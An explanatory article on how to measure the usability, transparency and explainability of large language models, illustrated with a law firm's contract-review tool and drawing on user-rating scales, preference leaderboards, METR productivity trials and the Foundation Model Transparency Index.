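# Measuring the usability, transparency and explainability of large AI models

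## What usability, transparency and explainability mean, and what measuring them involves

Buyers, regulators and researchers look for usability, transparency and explainability in artificial intelligence systems. Usability is how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular users can reach particular goals with a system in a particular setting. Transparency is how much outsiders can find out about a system, how it was made and how it is used. Explainability is how well anyone can explain how a system reached a particular output. All three are harder to measure than accuracy, which an examiner can often measure by counting correct answers. They are hardest to measure in large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, because these models produce free text and many of them run on computers that only their developers can inspect.

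A law firm holds several thousand commercial contracts and wants to know which ones a party may end early. Its software sends each relevant clause over the internet to a closed model, whose developer keeps its inner workings private, with a prompt to determine whether the clause allows early termination. The model returns an answer with a few sentences of reasons, and a lawyer accepts or rejects it. Before relying on the tool, the firm wants to know whether it helps the lawyers (usability), what the developer built it on (transparency), why it gave a particular answer (explainability), and how sure to be that the answer is right. The last depends partly on calibration, which is how closely the model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right.

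### Definitions, and cases where the properties come apart

The usual definition of usability comes from *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard that covers buildings and consumer products as well as software. It defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users achieve their goals. Efficiency is the resources they use, usually time, effort or money, relative to the results. Satisfaction is the extent to which their physical, cognitive and emotional responses to use meet their needs and expectations. At the law firm, these might be the share of clauses a lawyer reads correctly, the minutes spent on each clause, and the lawyers' own ratings of the tool.

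ISO also treats usability as an outcome of use, not an attribute of the product. The same contract tool may work well for a senior property lawyer, who spots a bad answer at once, but badly for a trainee. A usability score therefore means little unless the reader knows who used the product, for which task and in what setting.

A common reference for the other two properties is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST distinguishes transparency, which concerns what happened in the system, from explainability, which concerns how the system made a decision, and interpretability, which concerns why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. Suppose the tool answers "yes" to a clause in a lease. Transparency covers a record of which model version produced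 the answer and what its developer has published about the training data. An account of how the wording of the clause led to "yes" is part of explainability. The lawyer may still not know whether "yes" means that the tenant can leave next month at no cost or only that the lease contains some right to terminate, which is a gap in interpretability in NIST's sense.

Researchers who study language models often use "interpretability" differently from NIST. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that some researchers treat it as a synonym for explainability, while the traditional distinction defines it as the extent to which a human can understand a model's inner workings directly, without further processing. A small decision tree is interpretable in this sense, but a large neural network is not and needs secondary methods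 to explain its outputs. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes interpretability, a passive property of the model, from explainability, which involves active processes that produce reasons people can understand. A claim that a model is "interpretable" can therefore concern its internals or the meaning of its output, and evidence for one does little to support the other. NIST's wording may also change, since the agency is revising its framework. The notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) mentions a White House request to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which would not affect these definitions.

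Each of the three properties can occur without the other two:

- **Usable only.** A phone app translates menus well enough for any traveler, but its maker publishes nothing about the model, and nobody can say why it rendered one dish as it did.
- **Transparent only.** A university group releases a model with all its training data, code and internal numbers, but no interface. A lawyer who cannot program gets no answer out of it, and billions of published numbers do not amount to an account of any one output.
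- **Explainable only.** An old rule-based loan system prints the exact rule behind every refusal. Its vendor discloses nothing about where the rules came from or how often they misjudge applicants, and clerks need half an hour of coded entries for each case.

None of these properties guarantees that a system is good. NIST says that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that outsiders will struggle to tell whether an opaque system has these qualities.

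Finer divisions matter when choosing metrics. *From Performance to Purpose* (Levinson and Feldman, 2026) sorts metrics for language models into a taxonomy that includes separate components for the interface, the linking of claims to source material, and the presence of a legible rationale. An answer that cites clause 14.2 does well on linking claims to sources, but it may still not tell the lawyer how the model got from that clause to "yes".

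### How a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The clause and the firm's question enter as one sequence. The software around the model picks a next token, often at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds. Most current models use a design called the Transformer. Its central operation, as Atakishiyev and colleagues explain, turns the numerical representation of each token into a weighted sum over the tokens in the sequence, so "terminate" can take on a different meaning when "may not" comes before it.

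The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how this computation runs. During training, the developer's software repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a very large body of text. Hohensinner and colleagues report that the number of weights grew from 117 million in OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018 to 175 billion in GPT-3 in 2020 and one trillion in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 in 2025. They also point out that weights do not link back to the training data. Even someone with every weight of the law firm's model could not look up where its handling of termination clauses came from. A model is open-weight if its developer makes the weights available to others and closed-weight, like the law firm's, if not.

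The probabilities themselves come out of a short formula. In the last step of each round the model has a score *z* for every token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all tokens j in the vocabulary.

If a model's vocabulary had only three tokens, "Yes", "No" and "It", with scores of 3, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A log-probability is the logarithm of a probability, here about −0.17 for "Yes" and −2.17 for "No". The closer it is to zero, the more probable the token. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole sentence is the product of many small numbers, and logarithms turn that multiplication into addition. Some providers return log-probabilities with the output, and a firm might want to use them to judge how sure to be of an answer.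 However, 0.84 is the probability that the model gives to "Yes" as the next token, which is a different quantity from the probability that the clause allows early termination. Only a comparison with correct answers can show how close the two are.

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. For the lease, it might set out the notice period, the minimum term and an exception for unpaid rent before reaching a conclusion. Writing out these steps can change the answer, because they consist of tokens and each new token depends on those before it. Atakishiyev and colleagues caution that it remains unclear how well a model's output matches the reasoning it presents, so the lawyer cannot assume that a chain of thought describes how the model reached its answer, even though it reads like an explanation.

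The firm reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. The firm's software sends the clause and the question to the provider's computers and gets text back, while the weights stay with the provider. Hohensinner and colleagues place training data, prompts, output tokens and log-probabilities outside the system, and the weights, layers and architecture inside it. A grey zone between them contains steps that may or may not exist in a given product, such as software that rewrites a prompt before the model receives it or filters that alter the answer. A customer using an API usually cannot tell whether an odd answer came from the model or from one of these steps.

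### What makes a metric good

A metric is a rule that turns observations into a number, and a good one starts with a plain statement of what the number measures. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), which borrows its ideas of validity from psychological testing, starts with the choice between a criterion and a construct. A criterion is an outcome that someone can observe more or less directly, such as the share of last year's leases on which an AI tool agreed with a senior partner. A construct is something abstract that people infer from observations, such as "understanding contracts". The next step is to state the claim explicitly. If a sales brochure cites agreement on last year's leases to show that the tool understands contract law, it has moved from a criterion to a construct, but its evidence covers only the leases.

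Usability, transparency and explainability are constructs, so every number for them comes from a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the property itself. Minutes per clause can stand in for efficiency, a count of published facts for transparency, and a reader's rating of an explanation for explainability. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the property it is named after. A proxy can leave out part of the property, as minutes per clause leaves out whether the lawyer got the clause right. It can also reflect something else, since readers may rate an explanation higher because it is fluently written. NIST warns in its framework that metrics may inadvertently reflect factors unrelated to the underlying impact, and that people can oversimplify them, game them or come to rely on them in unexpected ways.

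A proxy can rise while the property it stands for falls, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the firm judges its tool by acceptance rate, on the theory that lawyers accept answers that help them. In a batch of 100 clauses, the tool is right on 80. The lawyers accept 75 answers, of which 3 are wrong, and read the other 25 clauses themselves. The provider then rewrites the tool's style so that every answer sounds assured. The tool is still right on 80 of the same clauses, but now the lawyers accept 95 answers, of which 16 are wrong. The acceptance rate has risen from 75 to 95 percent, but if the lawyers make no mistakes on the clauses they read themselves, the share of clauses that the firm reads correctly has fallen from 97 to 84 percent. The tool has become less effective by ISO's definition. It has probably also become quicker to use, so a manager who checked minutes per clause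 as well would see another apparent improvement.

A metric should also give the same result when the measurement is repeated. This is difficult with language models because the random choice of tokens can produce different answers to the same question. Levinson and Feldman distinguish reproducibility, the consistency of output under identical prompts, from robustness, its consistency under prompts that are worded differently but mean the same thing. The firm can check reproducibility by sending one clause twenty times, and robustness by asking whether the tenant may "terminate early" and then whether the tenant may "leave before the end of the term".

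The choice of test questions also affects a score by chance. If the tool is right on 85 percent of 200 randomly chosen clauses, the standard error is the square root of 0.85 × 0.15 / 200, or about 2.5 percentage points, and a 95 percent interval runs from roughly 80 to 90. A rival's score of 88 percent on another 200 clauses is therefore not enough to show that the rival is better. In the report AI 800-3, NIST tested a more elaborate method, generalized linear mixed models, on 22 leading language models, all reached through APIs, and three popular benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). These statistical models can estimate how difficult each question is and divide the variation in scores among its sources. NIST found that they gave correct estimates of accuracy beyond the particular questions asked, and quantified the uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use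 regression.

A measurement can be repeatable without being valid. Counting the words in an explanation gives the same number every time, but the lawyer can't use that number to judge whether the explanation is true. Validity can also depend on context, so a score on short English leases may not hold for long shipping contracts. NIST's *Measure*, in its guidance on metrics, recommends that organizations assess external validity, the degree to which measurements from one context hold in others.

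There are no settled methods for measuring these properties yet. In 2023 NIST listed the lack of consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure trustworthiness as one of the obstacles to managing AI risk. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft guidance on language model tests that NIST released for comment in early 2026, still described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". NIST advises organizations to write down which properties they will not or cannot measure, and why. A law firm that can access the model only through an API would probably list much of what the developer built the tool on.

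## Measuring usability in studies with users

The law firm can measure usability without the developer's help, because the evidence comes from its own lawyers at work. Questionnaires measure how satisfied the lawyers are, while task measures such as time and errors show efficiency and effectiveness. Preference votes, in which people choose between two answers, have also become popular because of language models. All three methods can give a good score to a model that writes fluently but gives wrong answers.

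### Questionnaires

The most common usability questionnaire is the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke devised in 1986. A user marks ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favorable and the even-numbered ones unfavorable, so an odd item earns the answer minus 1 and an even item earns 5 minus the answer. Each item then contributes between 0 and 4 points, and multiplying the sum by 2.5 stretches the range to 0–100. Here are one lawyer's invented answers about the contract tool, with the statements shortened from the wording in *System Usability Scale (SUS) Score Calculator*, an online scoring tool:

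| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would like to use it often | 4 | 3 |
| 2. Needlessly complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. Easy to use | 5 | 4 |
| 4. Would need technical support | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Functions fit together well | 4 | 3 |
| 6. Too inconsistent | 3 | 2 |
| 7. Most people would learn it fast | 5 | 4 |
| 8. Cumbersome | 2 | 3 |
| 9. Felt confident using it | 4 | 3 |
| 10. Had a lot to learn first | 2 | 3 |

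The points add up to 32, so the lawyer's score is 80. Practitioners interpret this score, which is not a percentage, by comparing it with those of other products. In a large collection of industrial studies, the median score is 68, and a score of 80 is higher than at least 85 percent of the others.

HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), an entry in a catalog of questionnaires, notes that Brooke's original paper reported no test of reliability or validity. Later studies put the reliability at about 0.9 out of 1, meaning that answers to the questionnaire's ten items largely rise and fall together, and found that the scores agree acceptably with other measures of usability. Most of that work concerned ordinary software and devices, where users usually notice failures such as a page not loading or a file not saving. Users may miss a language model's failure because it can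 look exactly like a success.

None of the ten statements is about whether the output was correct. The confident style that raised the acceptance rate in the earlier example could also raise the SUS score. If the lawyer found the tool less inconsistent (item 6 drops from 3 to 1) and felt more confident using it (item 9 rises from 4 to 5), her score would rise from 80 to 87.5.

Small samples are a more ordinary weakness. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot study of a generative AI platform for training mindfulness skills, reports mean SUS scores of 69.5 for its Web group, 76.7 for its Chatbot group and 73.4 for the group that used the new platform. If the 42 people who finished the study were split evenly among the groups, each mean has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the scores do not show which version people found easiest to use. The paper presents the scores as preliminary support for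 usability, not as evidence that the training works.

A shorter questionnaire, the UMUX-Lite, has two statements, one saying that the system's capabilities meet the user's requirements and the other that it is easy to use. In the seven-point version, the score is (sum of the two answers − 2) × 100/12, so two answers of 6 give 83. A firm could ask its lawyers to complete it every week without burdening them much. The statement about requirements comes closer to measuring effectiveness than anything in the SUS, but a lawyer's answer can reflect only the errors she has noticed.

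Neither questionnaire was designed for conversational systems. *ChatGPT and U(X)* (2025) reviews how researchers had measured people's experience of ChatGPT, and says that both what to measure and how to measure it are still unclear. The BOT Usability Scale was designed for chatbots. The eleven items in its short version cover how easily people find the chatbot, whether it keeps track of the conversation, whether its responses seem clear and accurate, privacy, and waiting time. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents a questionnaire on how reliable users think a language model is. Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact. In the scale's validation study, each participant used two of five commercial systems, which included the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and filled in the scale after each.

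The accuracy items on these scales measure perceived accuracy. For example, a trainee who does not know that a break clause lapses when the rent is late will not rate the tool lower for omitting this condition.

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire from the 1980s, measures workload. Users rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, each from 0 to 100, with lower performance ratings meaning better performance. The simplest overall score is the average of the six ratings. A lawyer who gives 60, 5, 40, 50, 25 and 20 has a workload score of 33. If her score falls after the firm introduces the tool, the tool may be finding the relevant wording for her, or she may have stopped checking its answers.

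In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested how far users' ratings on standard scales reflect the quality of the model. They used questions on usefulness and ease of use from an established questionnaire on technology acceptance, plus a scale of perceived intelligence. Each of 162 American crowd workers used one of six models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since overtaken all six. Before using the model, each person read a page that described it accurately, as stronger than it was, or as weaker than it was. The tasks were to recreate an image, write a message for a job application and invent funny acronyms. GPT-5 graded the results, and human raters checked a sample of its grades.

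The quality of the work rose with the model's true capability regardless of how the model was described, but people's ratings of the model depended on the description. Before use, people who expected a stronger model rated it 4.21 out of 5 for usefulness and ease, compared with 3.96 among those who expected a weaker one. The gap narrowed after three tasks but did not close. Changes in a person's ratings over the session had no detectable link with how well the tasks went (coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11 on the two scales). They were clearly linked with whether the model met expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and with how much the person's confidence in working with it grew (0.47 and 0.36).

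Expectations, confidence and ratings all came from the same person in the same session, so a good mood could have raised all three. Success at the tasks was also largely a matter of taste. A missed legal deadline is a clearer failure than a weak acronym, so a lawyer's ratings may follow the tool's performance more closely. Still, if a firm introduces its tool with a sales presentation, the presentation will probably influence the ratings somewhat.

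### Task measures and records of the interaction

Task measures do not depend on opinion in the same way. The firm can record the success rate (the share of clauses read correctly), the minutes per clause, the kinds of error that remained, and how much of the tool's draft the lawyer had to change. Time is easy to record, but measuring the success rate takes more work because a senior partner has to read the same clauses and settle the correct answers.

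Researchers often measure changes to a draft by edit distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to produce the final text. Changing "may terminate" to "may not terminate" takes only four insertions but reverses the lawyer's advice, while rewording a paragraph for style can take hundreds of edits without changing its substance. Edit distance can also be low because the reader did not check the draft closely. On the acronym task, Morabito and colleagues found that people who believed their model was stronger than it was handed in text about twice as close to the model's wording as people who believed it was weaker than it was, but their work was no better.

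*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) sets out a framework called HALIE that combines task measures with questionnaires. Most tests of language models at the time scored the quality of a finished text from a third party's point of view. HALIE also covers the process of using the model, the user's own point of view, and preferences such as enjoyment. Each metric looks at either output or process, from either the third party's or the user's point of view, and measures either quality or preference, which gives eight kinds of metric. To score the process, the software keeps an interaction trace, a record of what was on the screen at each step and what the user did next. For the contract tool, a trace might show that a lawyer rephrased her question about a lease three times before she got a usable answer, which the answer alone would not show.

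In one of HALIE's five tasks, 342 crowd workers took multiple-choice quizzes, with help from a model on half of the questions. The models were three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and a rival from AI21 Labs called Jurassic-1 Jumbo. All four are long out of date, so the interest now lies in how the measures relate to one another:

| Model | Correct answers | Minutes per question | Queries per question | Helpfulness (out of 5) |
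|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 69% | 1.36 | 1.78 | 4.60 |
| Jumbo | 54% | 1.67 | 2.32 | 3.26 |
| TextBabbage | 52% | 1.77 | 2.57 | 3.84 |
| Davinci | 48% | 2.09 | 2.66 | 3.52 |

TextDavinci came first on every measure. Among the other models, users' ratings did not always match their results. People got about as many questions right with Jumbo as with TextBabbage, and needed slightly fewer queries, but they rated TextBabbage clearly more helpful. They also rated it more fluent (3.84 against 3.17), which may explain some of the difference. A model's accuracy when answering alone also did not predict how useful it would be to a person. TextBabbage was the worst of the four at answering nutrition questions alone, but it tied for best as an assistant on the same questions.

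The crossword task showed more clearly that helpfulness ratings can differ from performance. Users rated TextDavinci significantly more helpful than the other models, but they got significantly more letters right with it in only one of five puzzles. In another puzzle, people did worse with TextDavinci and TextBabbage, the two models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Lee and colleagues suggest that these models could produce confident, fluent misinformation that users mistook for help.

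### Preference votes

Votes are easy to collect in large numbers because they need neither an answer key nor a long questionnaire. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where a visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. It later became LMArena, and had gathered over 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

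To turn votes into a ranking, the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a single strength, ξ. The probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(ξ(B) − ξ(A)))

Software finds the strengths that make the votes cast most probable. The site shows some pairs more often than others to get more information from each vote, so the software gives less weight to votes on pairs that were more likely to appear. It also calculates a margin of error for each strength, and models whose margins overlap can share a rank.

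Published ratings use a scale that is easier to read. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a study of a similar site run by the French government, multiplies each strength by 400/ln(10) and adds 1,000. A lead of 400 points then means odds of ten to one. Suppose model A is rated 1,100 and model B 1,000. The difference in strength is 100 × ln(10)/400, or 0.576, and 1/(1 + exp(−0.576)) is 0.64, so A should win about 64 of every 100 votes that pick a winner. The same holds for ratings of 1,600 and 1,500, because only differences matter. The firm therefore can't use a high rating to determine how often a model's answers are good enough to use.

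Public votes carry some information about quality. Chiang and colleagues found that they agreed well with the votes of expert raters. But voters also respond to other things. *compar:IA* (2026), the French site's paper, lists tone, length, speed of response and careless reading among the possible influences. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that such votes tend to favor perceived helpfulness and put only weak pressure on models to be factually correct.

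Zilinskas and colleagues measured the effect of presentation in about 137,000 French votes on 116 models. With other measured features held constant, an answer with one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) more bold text than its rival had 11 percent higher odds of winning. An answer whose vocabulary was one standard deviation more varied had 16.8 percent higher odds. In an otherwise even contest, these answers would win about 53 and 54 percent of the time, respectively. Each effect is small, but the effects add up for models that format heavily in almost every answer. When the researchers adjusted the ranking for formatting, length and language, 36 models moved by ten places or more, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell by 48.

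It is less clear that the adjusted ranking is better. A longer answer may be more complete, and bold text may help a reader find the notice period in a long reply. Comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that adjustment made the ranking reflect capability more closely, and Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both versions side by side. That seems right, since an answer that users find easier to read is more usable, whether or not it is more accurate.

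Citations are a more worrying case for a law firm, because readers take them as a sign that someone can check the claim. *Search Arena* (2025) collected votes on models that search the web, and classified whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Answers with more supporting citations tended to get more votes (a coefficient of 0.29), but so did answers with more irrelevant ones (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

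Other voters were more careful. On *SciArena* (2025), where the questions concern scientific literature, people preferred citations that matched the claims, and length influenced them less than on Search Arena (0.14 against 0.33). *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of research answers preferred more varied citations but fewer in total, and marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list. Length still strongly affected their choices. Because the subject and setting affect how people vote, the firm would learn more from a vote among property lawyers on lease questions than from a public ranking.

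Voters' standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. In fourteen pairs that appeared often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. Individual voters became harsher, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. In 2024, though, the stronger model in a pair kept winning the same share of decisive votes, so people's view of which model was better held steady even as their standard for an acceptable answer rose.

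The data include labels for each prompt's difficulty but not the prompts themselves, so people may have started asking harder questions in ways that the labels miss. The same thing could still easily happen at the firm, where a fall in the lawyers' satisfaction over a year could mean that the tool has become worse or that the lawyers have tried something better at home. Chen and colleagues show that verdicts on other unchanged models can serve as a reference. Subtracting the drift in those verdicts cut the average rise in a model's "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. The firm could create a similar reference by mixing some of last year's answers into each new survey.

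### Felt and measured efficiency

Asking users about efficiency, one part of usability, works only if they know how much time a tool saves them. The best test of whether they do is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomized trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, that took about two hours each, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI.

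When AI was allowed, participants could use any tool, and mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded the time they spent on each task and usually filmed their screens. The effect of AI is the average time with AI allowed divided by the average time without it, minus 1, so a negative number means people finished sooner with AI. The researchers adjusted for the forecast difficulty of the tasks, because the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder.

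| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate afterward | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

The developers expected a task that takes an hour without AI to take about 46 minutes with it. Afterward, they believed it had taken 48 minutes, but it had actually taken about 71. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 39 percent more time, but the gap between the believed and measured times is much larger than that uncertainty.

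The developers generally judged time fairly well. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the real times at about 0.6, and the measured result is based on hours that they reported. But they misjudged the comparison with a version of the task that they never did. A lawyer who has just read a lease with the tool's help faces the same problem, because she cannot also read it for the first time without help.

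Screen recordings suggest that with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which Becker and colleagues list as a possible factor without clear evidence for it. If it is right, the developers may have mistaken easier work for faster work, which would be a reason to measure workload with NASA-TLX as well as completion time.

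The developers in the trial knew their large, demanding projects extremely well, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to beginners or new projects. The AI models used in the trial are also old by now. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported raw results that point toward a speedup. Among the ten developers who returned from the original trial, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Among the 47 newly recruited developers, tasks took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

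Both intervals include zero, but METR's main concern about its results is that developers had started to avoid the condition without AI. Some refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Those who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task had taken, since they worked on something else while they waited.

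Random assignment makes two groups of tasks comparable only if people submit the tasks and then do them. Here the missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helps most, so METR believes the raw results understate the speedup. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the new data suggest a material acceleration from recent models, but the fuller account calls the same data very weak evidence for the size of that acceleration. The developers' good opinion of AI was probably more accurate in 2026 than a year earlier, but it also made the experiment unreliable as a way to check that opinion.

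The remaining method is self-report, which is known to be unreliable. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of the work they produced, respondents gave lower median estimates, between 1.4 and 2 times. The difference makes sense because AI lets people quickly do things they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for a small dataset. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR was able to check the public work of two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

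METR still considers surveys worth running, because they are cheap and can cover people and questions that experiments cannot. But no formula can correct their results. The developers in the 2025 trial overestimated the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points, but that figure comes from 16 people working on their own projects with the tools of that spring, so subtracting it from a lawyer's estimate in 2026 would be guesswork.

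METR's possible replacements for the broken design include shorter experiments with better pay, and trials that assign whole developers, rather than single tasks, to work with or without AI. Assigning whole developers makes it even harder to recruit people who refuse to give up AI, and requires more participants to detect the same effect. Another option is to give everyone fixed tasks so that nobody can hold back the ones they dread, but this is less realistic because the tasks are no longer the participants' own work.

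A law firm can run such a study more easily than METR can, because it has thousands of old contracts that resemble the new ones. It could take 100 clauses for which a senior partner has already settled the answer, randomly assign which of them each lawyer reads with the tool, and record the time taken and the mistakes made. If the lawyers also estimate how much time the tool saved them, the firm can compare their estimates with the measured times, at least for this tool and this kind of lease.

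## Scoring what developers disclose

Lawyers who use an AI contract tool can judge for themselves whether it is usable, but they depend on the developer to tell them what text the model was trained on and whether the clauses they send will be used to train a later version. Researchers measure transparency by comparing what developers publish with a list of facts that an outsider might want, so a score depends heavily on which facts are on the list and what counts as disclosing one.

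### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known list is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have run since October 2023. A foundation model, such as the one behind the contract tool, is a large, general model that others adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which took the team a year.

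They first wrote 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, and had an advisory board and outside researchers review them. There are 34 "upstream" indicators on what went into the model, such as data, labor and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release. The remaining 36, called "downstream", cover what happens afterward, from usage policies to the number of users. Each indicator has a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a good answer. Here is the one on hardware, with two answers that companies gave:

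| Compute hardware for final training run | |
|---|---|
| Definition | Whether the developer discloses the amount and type of the primary hardware behind the model |
| An answer that passes | AI21 Labs, on Jamba: about 1,500 processors (Nvidia A100s and H100s and Google TPU v4s), roughly 60 percent Nvidia and 40 percent Google |
| An answer that fails | Meta, on Llama 4: 7.38 million hours of computation on Nvidia H100s |

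Meta named the chip and the total hours but not the number of chips. Its answer would fit 10,000 chips running for a month or 50,000 running for six days. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips for an older model. AI21's 2025 answer was vaguer but still earned the point, because the indicator is scored yes or no and any answer that meets the threshold receives the same score.

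The team contacted 23 developers of prominent models, and seven agreed to write a report on their flagship model. The team considered six more developers too important to leave out, so it wrote their reports from public documents. The others, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined or did not reply. One said that this kind of transparency does not suit companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

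For the six reports it wrote itself, the team also used an AI agent built on Claude 4 to search for information. On average, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed for 13 indicators per company, but missed material they had found for 8. It also returned irrelevant passages that looked relevant, so experts had to check everything it found.

Two team members then scored each company on each indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. That is good reliability, but it doesn't establish that the total measures transparency. Finally, each company had a week to respond to its draft score. On average, companies corrected or expanded their answers on about 19 indicators, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. A score therefore reflects both what a company is willing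 to disclose and how much work its staff put into the exercise.

### Results of the 2025 edition

The mean score was 40.69 out of 100:

| Company | Score | Weights | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Open | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Closed | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Open | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Closed | Index team |
| Google | 41 | Closed | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Closed | Company |
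| OpenAI | 35 | Closed | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Open | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | Open | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Open | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | Closed | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | Closed | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | Closed | Index team |

Companies scored lowest on the properties of training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15 percent of the points on average. The next lowest averages were 25 percent for data about use after release, 26 percent for computing power and 29 percent for impact, which covers who uses the model and for what. No company published detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. Companies scored highest on safeguards for those who build on the model (75 percent) and on release and acceptable-use policies (69 percent each). They have their own reasons to publish these documents. For example, terms of use can help a developer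 defend itself in court.

Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat them. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that figure, a buyer comparing benchmark scores can't tell whether a model solved a problem or its training data included the answer.

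Some companies give reasons for not disclosing more. Google argues that exact figures on computing power, combined with details of the model's design, would reveal trade secrets and could help attackers reverse-engineer its approach. Anthropic's report describes the information as proprietary on 27 of the 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues reply that IBM earned every upstream point, so nothing in the market prevents full disclosure. But IBM was describing a model that cost about $10 million to build, and it probably had less to lose than a company at the frontier. Withholding information can be a reasonable business decision even when it leaves customers uninformed.

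Stanford's center also has partnerships with Google and IBM, and one of the researchers joined Google after the team finished scoring. Wan and colleagues disclose these ties and say that the partnerships did not affect the scores.

The total can mislead a buyer who needs a particular fact. Anthropic scored 11 points higher than OpenAI overall, but only OpenAI earned the point for its policy on keeping and deleting data. Anthropic missed it because it left unclear how a user's deletion request affects training data. A law firm with confidential contracts might care more about that indicator than about the organization chart or the water that training consumed, each of which is also worth one point. The firm would learn more by reading each company's current answers on the dozen indicators that bear on its work.

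### Whether transparency really fell

The mean score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The companies, the indicators and the way of gathering information all changed over that period, so the rise and fall may not reflect changes in how open companies were.

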